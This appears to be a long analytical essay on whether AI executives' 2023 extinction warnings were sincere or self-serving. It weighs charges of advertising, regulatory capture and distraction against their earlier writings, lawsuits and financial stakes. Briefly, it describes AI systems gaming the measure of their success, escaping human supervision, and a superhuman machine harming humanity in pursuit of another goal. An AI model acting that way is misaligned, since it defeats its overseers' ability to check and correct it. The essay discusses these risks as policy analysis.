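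For AI, success would therefore require at least the United States and China to accept that the technology endangers everyone and that this matters more than which of them leads. The extinction statement might help a little with the first belief, but the testimonies probably didn't help with the second. Altman and Amodei put humanity first in the extinction statement, but in Washington they appealed to national interests. Altman told Senator Welch that a badly run agency might let China get ahead, and Amodei argued that giving up the technology would hand its power to adversaries. This is hardly surprising, since both were speaking to American legislators, whose job is to protect Americans.

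The two aims don't always conflict. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give examples that closely match Amodei's proposals. A government might make companies guard their model weights only to stop China from copying them, but this would also keep the models from terrorists. It might require safeguards against biological misuse to protect its own citizens, which would make everyone safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that states gave up their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons and negotiated a treaty afterwards. They also describe how treating AI as a national security issue can lead states to race each other and, at the extreme, attack a rival's data centres.

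*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) concludes that none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. That verdict is harsh if arms-control treaties count as partial successes. The signers of the extinction statement asked the world to treat AI like nuclear war, but by the paper's standard, the world has never treated nuclear war as a common threat to humanity.

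Not everyone agrees that making AI a security issue would be welcome. Hobson and Corry (2023) observe in *Existential security* that Sears presents security largely as a positive way to get existential risks taken seriously. Wæver's doubts about the label apply here too.

### Who benefits from the warning?

Unlike a minister who warns of an invasion, the executives were building what they warned about and could have stopped. We can learn little about the aims of such speakers from a theory based only on what they say and whether audiences accept it.

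Floyd, in *Security and the Environment* (2010), tries to fill this gap by comparing the warning with what the speaker does afterwards. If the two match, she infers that the speaker meant to protect the thing said to be in danger, and calls the securitization "referent object benefiting". If they don't, she looks for advantages to the speaker, such as continued funding or a reason to exist, and calls it "agent benefiting". Her main example is the Clinton administration, which described environmental damage as a national security issue in the 1990s. She argues that its policies didn't match its words and that it benefited more than the American people did.

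Floyd's test is fairer to the executives than it may sound. Profit alone doesn't make a warning agent-benefiting. A fire brigade gets its budget because people fear fires, and nobody holds this against it as long as it puts them out. A licensing law might protect the public and also suit OpenAI, in which case the question would be whether the protection was real. (The particular advantages that critics alleged need separate treatment.)

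Applying it here is difficult for two reasons. First, Floyd was studying a government that could carry out its own policies, whereas Altman could only ask Congress for a law, so a failure to pass one would not show what he intended. The relevant practice is what the companies controlled, such as how fast they trained new models and how much they spent on safety. Second, words and practice can differ for innocent reasons. A company may sincerely intend to be careful and then become less careful when a rival releases something better. People harmed by the result might not care whether the company was sincere, but it matters when inferring what the speaker intended in 2023.

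Floyd's essay for E-International Relations also sets conditions for a morally right securitization. There must be an objective threat to survival, the thing protected must contribute to human well-being, and the response must suit the threat, which includes the securitizing actor being sincere. She judged that climate change did not yet objectively threaten the West's survival, so securitizing it was unjustified.

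Humanity easily qualifies as worth protecting. The executives' reassurances about their current products would count against emergency measures in 2023. But Floyd's condition about the threat works best for dangers that grow slowly enough for people to see when they cross the threshold. It is less helpful if, as the executives sometimes suggested, the next system somebody trains might be the dangerous one.

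### Earlier people who raised the alarm

Nuclear physicists are the obvious comparison, and they gave two warnings. The first was a 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, drafted largely by Leo Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein, which said that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them. This warning fits the model very well, because it involved an enemy, a race against time and a listener who could order a programme. The second came after the war, when many of the physicists who had built the bomb campaigned for international control of atomic energy. Their referent object, the thing they wanted to protect, was now the whole world.

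The physicists, like the executives, had helped to create the danger. But the American government owned the bombs by then, so the physicists could no longer stop anything, and they had no company whose value depended on the next bomb. Their audience was also easier to convince in one respect, because nobody after Hiroshima doubted that the weapon worked. The executives gave their warnings while they still controlled the technology and before they could show anyone the danger.

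Molecular biologists are a better comparison for people who could stop the work they warn about. In 1974 Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they understood the hazards, and they put off their own. A conference at Asilomar in California the following year replaced the pause with safety rules. However, the biologists mostly worked in universities, and they paused only some experiments for a short time. Altman and Amodei would have been asking investors to accept losing a lead worth billions of dollars, perhaps without knowing when the pause would end.

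Cybersecurity companies, like the AI executives, have something to sell. A company that sells antivirus software gains customers when people fear viruses, so buyers have good reason to check its claims. But it doesn't write the viruses, and it recommends its own product as the remedy. Altman's company was building the technology he warned about, and the remedy he recommended was to require a licence for it. The comparison fits Amodei slightly better, because he argued that the best protection against powerful AI often involves powerful AI, which Anthropic was building.

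### Does the theory add anything?

A sceptic could say that no theory is needed to understand what happened. Three businessmen said that their technology might be dangerous, two of them asked senators for regulation, and listeners wondered about their motives. Calling the testimony a securitizing move, a securitizing request or riskification adds no new facts, and scholars define these terms so differently that one can get almost any answer by choosing among the definitions. The theory is also designed to leave out whether AI is dangerous, which is what most people want to know.

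Much of this is right. The labels explain very little by themselves, and the disagreement over what counts as exceptional is partly a dispute about words. The theory is more useful as a checklist for considering separately how grave the danger was and what the speaker wanted done about it. The gap between the two is easy to miss in headlines about extinction. Floyd's distinction between moves and requests also helps in judging motive. If Altman and Amodei could only ask Congress to act, Congress's failure to pass a law is no evidence against their sincerity, but what they did with their own companies might be.

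## What did critics say the companies gained by warning, and do the charges hold?

Critics said the companies gained free advertising, rules that would keep out smaller rivals, and relief from pressure over the harm their products were already doing. The charge about rules is the strongest, because a licence with a fixed cost would favour large companies, although an exemption for small developers would remove most of that advantage. There is little evidence that the warnings brought in customers or money. The best experiments on whether the warnings distracted people from present harms found that those who had just read about extinction still worried about those harms, but the experiments don't show how legislators spend their time.

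### Profit, motive and truth

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her roof is about to leak. If she believes him, he will probably get the job, so he benefits from the warning. That doesn't show whether he warned her in order to get the job, or whether the roof will leak. She could check his price list to see what he stands to gain, and she could learn something about his motive by finding out whether he says the same to people who can't hire him. But to find out whether the roof will leak, she would need someone to inspect it.

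Many critics of the AI companies treated these questions as one. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, mostly kept them separate in a 2023 essay for Undark, a science magazine. He knew many of the people who had signed the extinction statement and thought most of them were genuinely worried, though he suspected that "market forces" had something to do with the warning. He also thought the risk was low and that the industry would benefit from the public's fear of it.

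### Advertising

The advertising charge is that warning of extinction makes a company more attractive to investors, customers and talented recruits, and that the company gives up almost nothing by doing it. A company that says its technology might end the human race also implies that the technology is, or soon will be, enormously powerful, and powerful technology attracts these groups.

Technology columnist Brian Merchant had made this charge in March 2023, writing that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. His newspaper, the Los Angeles Times, repeated it on the day the extinction statement appeared. The next day, Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) collected similar reactions, including one from Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, who called the statement "a 'look at me' by software people".

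Calo explained more fully how fear might sell AI. He thought a business or school that hears how powerful AI is will mostly worry about being left behind if it doesn't use it. A government may react the same way and decide that it must develop powerful AI before China does.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, attributed the warnings to vanity. He quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". On this view, the people building AI warn about it to boast without seeming to.

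Critics reasonably assumed that a warning implies power, but the three leaders were warning mainly about future systems, not the ones they were selling. Someone choosing a chatbot in 2023 learned nothing from the extinction statement about which was best. As advertising, the warnings would have worked much better on investors and on researchers deciding where to work, since both had reason to care about future systems. The narrower charge that the warnings helped companies attract these two groups is more plausible than the one most critics made.

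The charge that talk of extinction increased hype and investment still needs evidence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the warnings caused this. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT both attracted the money and frightened people. Uuk worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had published the letter asking for a pause, so they had an interest in the question too. Their explanation is still the more natural one. But the charge is unproven rather than refuted, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 if ChatGPT had been just as popular and its makers had kept quiet about the dangers.

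Nuclear energy companies always played down the risk of a catastrophe, Kayser-Bril (2026) observes in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions. He meant the comparison to show how unusual the AI companies' behaviour was, and it also suggests that fear is normally bad for business.

AI may be an exception, however. A reactor that could melt down doesn't produce more electricity than one that couldn't, so its owner gains nothing by mentioning the danger. But an AI system that could design a new pathogen might also be able to design a new medicine, so a warning about the first ability suggests the second. This is the best reason to take the advertising charge seriously, and it applies more to Amodei's warning about biology than to a general statement about extinction.

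By 2026 at least one investor was complaining that the warnings were bad publicity. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gavin Baker criticized Amodei on a podcast for feeding the public's dislike of AI, which had helped stir up opposition to new data centres. Amodei replied that warnings by AI leaders were not the main cause of that dislike, which he called a "crisis of trust". He said the most accurate criticism of companies like his was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

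Baker's complaint is only weak evidence about 2023. An advertisement can backfire, and a message that impresses investors may alarm the people who live next to a planned data centre. But if the warnings were a marketing plan, it had a serious drawback that somebody should have foreseen.

### Regulatory capture

On the day the extinction statement appeared, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suggested a different benefit, speculating that the publicity about danger might be connected to the executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared this to how social media companies such as Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and then got a say in the laws legislators wrote.

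Critics usually call this worry regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as policy that goes against the public interest and results from an industry's influence on policymakers. Influence alone isn't enough, since a company may persuade a government to do something sensible. In the classic version, which economists trace to George Stigler's work in 1971, established companies support strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out.

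Applied to the warnings, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Fear of extinction makes governments more willing to require licences for AI.
2. A licence is a small burden for a large company and a heavy one for a small company or for developers who give their models away.
3. Licences would therefore protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from competition.
4. The leaders of these companies spread the fear because they wanted that protection.

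A reader can accept everything except the last step, and Andreessen came close to explaining why that step may not matter. He borrowed the economists' story of the "Baptists and bootleggers" of the 1920s, when the United States banned alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal liquor. In the AI debate, he said, the bootleggers were the chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a cartel of approved companies.

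He thought the bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. Reformers had wanted to deal with banks that were too big to fail, but he wrote that by 2023 the same banks were much larger. He thought the bootleggers could win "even when the Baptists are right". If so, regulatory capture would still be a danger even if everyone who warned about AI was sincere.

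Andreessen was less consistent about who the bootleggers were. He first counted the chief executives among them, but later wrote of "the Baptists who are actually building and funding AI" and complained that their actions did not match their words. One person can be both a believer and a beneficiary, but then we learn little about his motive from the comparison. Andreessen also admitted that attacking people's motives was not enough and that their arguments deserved a hearing. He later said he would do something he would "normally not do" and question the believers' motives. The critic Alan Jacobs pointed out in his annotations to the essay that Andreessen had already called the other side "manipulative and venal".

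Other critics were mostly worried about open-source models. The investor Bill Gurley argued in September 2023 that leading AI companies were telling the government bad things about open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat", as Fortune (2023) reported. A free model that is nearly as good as a paid one pushes down the paid model's price. Its developers may earn nothing from it, so they would struggle to pay for a licence.

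Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google Brain and taught Altman at Stanford, made the charge in October 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him as saying that combining the idea that AI could cause extinction with burdensome licences produced a "colossally dumb" policy that would crush innovation. He said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He supported what he called thoughtful regulation. Ng stated the claim about motive more directly than the other critics, but the published extracts of his interview contain no evidence for it except that the companies would benefit.

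On 29 October Yann LeCun of Meta wrote, in a post that DailyAI reproduced, that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He accused a fellow scientist, along with "Geoff, and Yoshua" (Hinton and Bengio), of giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. He feared that if governments regulated open-source AI out of existence, a few companies in California and China would control what everyone read and watched. The people he criticised match Andreessen's two groups quite closely, with the professors as Baptists and the three chief executives as bootleggers.

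### What a licence would cost

How much a licence favours large companies depends on the details. In this invented example, a licence to train a powerful model costs every developer $5 million a year in tests, paperwork and lawyers. The last column shows what happens if the law exempts any company with revenue below $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Licence cost as a share of revenue | The same, with the exemption |
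|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| $600 million | 0.83 per cent | 0.83 per cent |
| $10 million | 50 per cent | Nothing |

Without the exemption, the cost would ruin the smallest company but barely affect the largest. This is the strongest form of the capture charge, and it doesn't require bad intentions. With the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing and the medium-sized one bears the heaviest burden. A company that grew just past the exemption threshold would pay about 1 per cent of its revenue, which would be a nuisance but is unlikely to ruin it.

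The threshold in the example comes from SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols for advanced models. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported exempting companies below the threshold to protect startups, and had proposed an early version of the exemption. He put Anthropic's revenue at a rate of $7 billion a year, so a rival could reach one-fourteenth of Anthropic's revenue before the law applied to it.

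Altman had also asked the Senate for lighter rules for small companies and open-source developers in 2023, months before Ng and LeCun spoke. So the capture charge against him depends on a further claim, such as that these exemptions tend to disappear while legislators are writing the law, or that they would not cover the rivals that mattered. The second claim has some merit, because Meta published open models but was very large, so an exemption for small companies would not have helped it. An exemption for models below a capability threshold would not have helped either, once Meta's models reached that threshold.

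Exemptions are also risky, because a company with little revenue can still raise enough money to train a dangerous model, and Altman had told senators that even a smaller model might do great harm. Someone who sincerely feared extinction would therefore want few exemptions, but so would someone who wanted to crush startups, so a demand for strict rules that cover everybody is poor evidence of motive. A request for generous exemptions is better evidence that a company isn't trying to shut out small rivals, although a critic could then ask how seriously the company takes the danger.

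### David Sacks and Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made the charge on 14 October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

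Sacks was answering an essay by Anthropic's Jack Clark, who wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. 404 Media quotes him calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Altman, by contrast, had told the Senate that GPT-4 was a tool and not a creature. Clark found Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of “regulatory capture”*.

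Amodei had anticipated the accusation when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, telling KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it. A week after Sacks' post, he pointed to the $500 million exemption and said that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

For SB 53, the exemption is a strong answer. The law leaves out nearly every startup and mainly requires the rest to publish documents, so it is hard to see how it could have been a plot against startups. The point about customers is weaker. Startups that build products on Claude are Anthropic's customers, but a capture strategy would target the startups that train their own models and compete with Anthropic.

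Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after he had left the post. He argued that an agency for AI would be like the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans wait for driving licences. Companies would wait in long queues to have their models approved, he said, while China went ahead. Amodei replied that Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage. He said that whether regulation protects or restrains big companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

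Kahn sided with Amodei. He pointed out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them. He conceded that large chains probably find it easier to comply, but said the public is better off with food safety rules than without them. The comparison is only partly helpful, because opening a restaurant is cheap compared with training a leading AI model, and a city can lose a few restaurants with little effect. AI has few leading developers because computing power is so expensive. Regulation would therefore be a minor reason for the lack of competition, but losing even one more competitor would matter more than losing a few restaurants.

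The risk of regulatory capture remained as the leaders' proposals became more detailed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. But Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists Google and OpenAI among the companies that Jensen Huang of Nvidia persuaded to sign a letter in favour of open models. Their signing doesn't show what they wanted in 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they have always wanted to destroy open models.

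People who study AI policy have often worried that the industry's influence would make rules too weak, rather than too strict. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and campaigning groups, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had. Asked what capture might look like, most described rules that were too weak, or no rules at all.

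The warnings look like a strange tool for capture, because a company that wants weak rules would not normally begin by telling the government that its product might kill everyone. But in 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said the industry exerted influence by setting the agenda, which means deciding what gets debated. A warning about extinction might help with that, even if no licensing law ever passed.

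### Distraction

The distraction charge is that talk of future extinction draws attention from what AI is already doing to people. Critics were making it before the extinction statement. When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the harms of AI were already here. They blamed the people and companies deploying the systems, and wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers. The editors of *Nature* made a similar argument in June. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, quotes their editorial as calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

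Calo argued that the companies would save money by focusing on extinction. Correcting biased or false output, protecting privacy and using less energy are all expensive, and shareholders would rather not pay for them. Addressing a threat that may never arrive costs much less. He imagined that "mitigating" it would mean vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. He admitted that society could in theory deal with both kinds of danger, but said that "in practice, money and attention are finite", and noted that the extinction statement itself used the word "priority".

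His guess about the white papers fits the 22-word statement, which asked for nothing specific. It doesn't fit what Altman told the Senate two weeks earlier or what Amodei said two months later. Between them, they called for licences and compulsory tests, which would have cost much more than a workshop.

Kayser-Bril compares the AI companies' warnings to the tobacco industry's tactics. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to ask for more research rather than fight the findings directly, and this delayed regulation for years. He argues that AI executives found a new method, which is to draw attention to a future harm instead of casting doubt on a present one. He doubts that anyone arranged this at a secret meeting and thinks the executives more likely saw how well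 the story worked and kept telling it.

He offers some evidence that the subject did change. Official papers from the American government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement in a speech and, moments later, praised voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up. A few months after that, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law.

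This shows the order of events but not that one caused another. Politicians weaken laws for many reasons, including the hope that local companies will grow. Kayser-Bril also treats the pause letter as part of the industry's strategy, although few people from the leading laboratories signed it. The comparison with tobacco also fails in an important way, because a cigarette company that asked for more research gave the government a reason to wait, while an AI company that warns of extinction gives it a reason to act. The alleged strategy works only if the government acts on the future danger instead of the present ones, and in a way that burdens the company less.

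Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from present harm.

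Swoboda and colleagues doubted most of these charges. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they did so by playing down risks. AI companies also respond to present embarrassments. In February 2024, Google withdrew a feature of its Gemini image generator after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one that concentrated on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues did grant that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

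Their point about legislation is the strongest, because the charge is ultimately about what governments do. But a list of laws on present harms can't show how many more governments might have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Their reply about executives also misses part of the charge. Even if executives usually dominate these debates, the extinction warnings could still have helped these particular executives do so.

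### An experiment on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

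The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

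People who had read about extinction were, on the whole, no less worried about immediate harms than the control group, which is evidence against the distraction charge. The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment they also slightly raised the rating of its ability to cause immediate harms, though this effect was weaker in the third experiment. In every group of that experiment, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

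One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Testing many hypotheses makes it easier to find an effect by chance, and after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, the result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger and partly designed to check the earlier ones, found no such drop. Their summary, that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, is therefore more accurate than the paper's title. Hoes was similarly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

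This is good evidence against a simple version of the charge, in which frightening people about the future makes them forget the present. It is less relevant to Calo's version. Survey respondents can rate both dangers highly, but a Senate committee with one free afternoon or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than months of news coverage. A proper test of the charge would measure how legislators, journalists and funders divided their time and money before and after the warnings.

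### Why most technology bosses didn't join in

Garrison Lovely, an American journalist, answered all these charges together in 2024. He reasoned that if talk of extinction served the technology industry, the heads of its largest companies should have promoted the idea most keenly. Most of them dismissed or avoided it. Nadella and Huang said they weren't worried. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Lovely found that Musk was the only head of a very large technology company who said plainly that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

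This works well against the broadest version of the charges. Ng blamed "large tech companies", and Business Insider summarized him as accusing "Big Tech", but most of Big Tech was saying the opposite. There is also some evidence that one of these companies expected such warnings to bring regulation it didn't want. According to *Genius Makers*, a book by the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings in 2014 because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

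Lovely's argument is much weaker against LeCun, who accused only three men. OpenAI and Anthropic were raising money on the promise of extremely powerful AI, so a claim about its power was more useful to them than to Amazon, which already made its money from shopping and data storage. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and would profit from its success whatever Nadella said about extinction.

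The argument does somewhat weaken the capture charge. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could all have paid for a licence as easily as OpenAI could. If licences were an obvious way to keep out competitors, more of these companies' leaders would probably have helped spread the fear. They may have thought that a new regulator would harm them more than a few startups would, or, in Meta's case, that the rules would restrict its open models. If either explanation is right, the benefits of licensing were less certain than the critics assumed.

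Huang still disagreed with Amodei in 2026. In the month that Hassabis proposed his watchdog, according to Axios, Amodei called for mandatory safety tests, while Huang argued that open models gave American developers and cybersecurity experts more tools. Huang also has a commercial interest in his position. He sells chips to almost everyone who trains a model, so he gains if there are many developers, and his optimism may help him as much as critics say Amodei's warnings help Amodei.

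Several accusers also had an interest in the outcome. LeCun worked for Meta, which relied on open models, and Andreessen and Sacks were venture capitalists, who make money when startups do well. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some accusations of capture that seemed to serve the accuser, and cited both Andreessen and LeCun. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) described technology leaders in general as lobbying for rules that suited them, though they didn't all want the same rules. If an interest in the outcome were enough to dismiss a warning, it would also be enough to dismiss these replies. LeCun's scientific reasons for thinking extinction unlikely deserve a hearing regardless of Meta's interests, as do Hinton's and Bengio's reasons for thinking it possible.

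## Did the speakers believe what they said?

The speakers probably did believe that AI was dangerous. Altman and Amodei had both written about the risks of advanced AI years before their companies sold chatbots. There is less evidence about Hassabis himself, but Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, had talked about extinction even earlier. It is much harder to establish how likely Altman, Amodei and Hassabis considered extinction in 2023, or whether they warned about it to protect people.

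Theories of speech acts and security disagree about how much a speaker's sincerity matters. Austin held that an insincere promise is an abuse but still a promise. The Copenhagen School largely sets intentions aside, because scholars can study a minister's speech and parliament's vote but not the minister's mind. Floyd gives intentions moral weight. Her theory of just securitization requires the speaker to sincerely intend to protect whatever he says is in danger. It borrows from traditional just war rules, under which a ruler with a good cause still acts wrongly if he fights for some other reason.

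Floyd's condition requires more than belief. An executive who is convinced that AI could kill everybody would still fail it if he mentioned the danger only because investors find it impressive. Belief leaves more evidence than intention does, especially when people write down their opinions before they have much to gain from them.

### What they said before they had a product

Altman published the essay that Senator Blumenthal later read from, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, on his blog in February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI existed. He was then running Y Combinator, which invests in startups. He opened with the sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and then argued for it. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. A superhuman machine, he argued, could do so without being evil. It might pursue some other goal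 and need the resources that people live on, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. He conceded that people might not be able to survive such a machine, and he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger but assume that it was very far off. The essay doesn't mention jobs, which Blumenthal suggested Altman had in mind.

Altman's other remarks are less consistent. In June 2015 he told an audience that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that things would be great. The 2023 remark is compatible with the extinction statement, which gave no probability, but not with the 2015 remark. Either he changed his mind or he was partly joking in 2015.

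Legg had spoken earlier and more explicitly. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, an online forum where people discussed the dangers of AI long before most researchers did, he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. Asked about the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI arrived, he said maybe 5 per cent, maybe 50, but he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. DeepMind was then about a year old and had nothing to sell. Hassabis had chosen to start the company with someone who held this view, which suggests that he took it seriously, though it doesn't show that he agreed.

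Amodei's early record is about safety in general. In 2016, while at Google Brain, he published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five other researchers, including Chris Olah and John Schulman, who would also sign the extinction statement. The paper deals with accidents, meaning harm from systems that do something their designers never intended. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or shut its eyes to avoid seeing any mess. The paper describes five research problems related to accidents, including how to stop a system from gaming the measure of its success and how people can supervise a system when they can't check everything it does.

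"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that Dario Amodei co-wrote, says that people can usefully discuss accidents without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence. The paper is good evidence that Amodei cared about safety long before he had a company to promote, but only weak evidence that he feared extinction. He may have kept quiet about a graver worry because many of his colleagues would have found it embarrassing, or he may have been less worried then.

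The most useful early evidence of what Hassabis believed is the terms on which he and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. They reportedly made Google agree to set up an ethics board and not to use their technology for military purposes. Such conditions can be stronger evidence of belief than an essay, because the buyer may offer less money or walk away. But a ban on military use is hardly a precaution against extinction, and Google never published the names of the board's members, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the board restrained anyone.

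The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited safety as a reason for starting their companies. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it promised to do research for the benefit of humanity without needing to make a profit, and mentioned how badly human-level AI could damage society if people built or used it wrongly. Anthropic's founders, Amodei and his colleagues, left OpenAI because they worried that it was not on a path to develop AI safely under Altman, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

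Amodei gave his own account in a message on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote about building powerful technology for the benefit of humankind, and about his father, who died of a disease that later became curable. He also mentioned misuse, economic disruption and the loss of control. This may all be true, but a founder's recollections on the day his company's shares begin trading are weaker evidence of what he believed than anything he wrote in 2016.

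### Belief as a way of raising money

A sceptic can reply that fear of AI helped these men even in the early days by attracting money and staff. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has worried about AI for many years, was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Elon Musk testified that he gave OpenAI roughly $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). In his 2024 lawsuit against the company, Musk accused Altman of winning him over by preying on his fear of AI's existential dangers.

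An email released through the lawsuit shows how hard it is to separate the motives. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He added that the project he had in mind would support regulation. The email was private, so Altman wasn't performing for the public or Congress, but he was writing to a very rich man who was known to be frightened of AI.

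The reply shows that there was some self-interest in the early warnings, but deception is unlikely to explain all of them. Legg, Altman and Amodei would have had to pretend for years to colleagues and backers, many of whom had thought about the subject as much as they had. A simpler explanation is that they were worried, and that their worry also turned out to be useful to them.

### What each man stood to gain

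The sums involved have grown enormously since 2023, at least for Amodei.

| | In 2023 | In November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | No shares of his own in OpenAI; a small indirect interest through Y Combinator | No direct shares and the same indirect interest, by his own account in October; large investments in other companies |
| Amodei | A founder's stake in Anthropic, of undisclosed size | About 237 million shares, worth roughly $23 billion; a pledge to give 80 per cent of his stake to charity |
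| Hassabis | A senior job at Alphabet, which had bought his company; holdings not public | The same |

Altman's position is the most disputed. When Senator Kennedy asked about his pay in May 2023, he said under oath that he had no equity in OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government, he confirmed in court three years later that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, which he ran when he co-founded OpenAI. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested Altman had misled the Senate.

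Sam Altman's statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI was accurate if "equity" means shares in his own name, but not if it means any financial interest in the company's success. OpenAI's website mentioned his holding through Y Combinator by the middle of 2023, but a senator listening to him would have concluded that he had no financial interest in the company. He could have prevented that by mentioning the holding in his answer.

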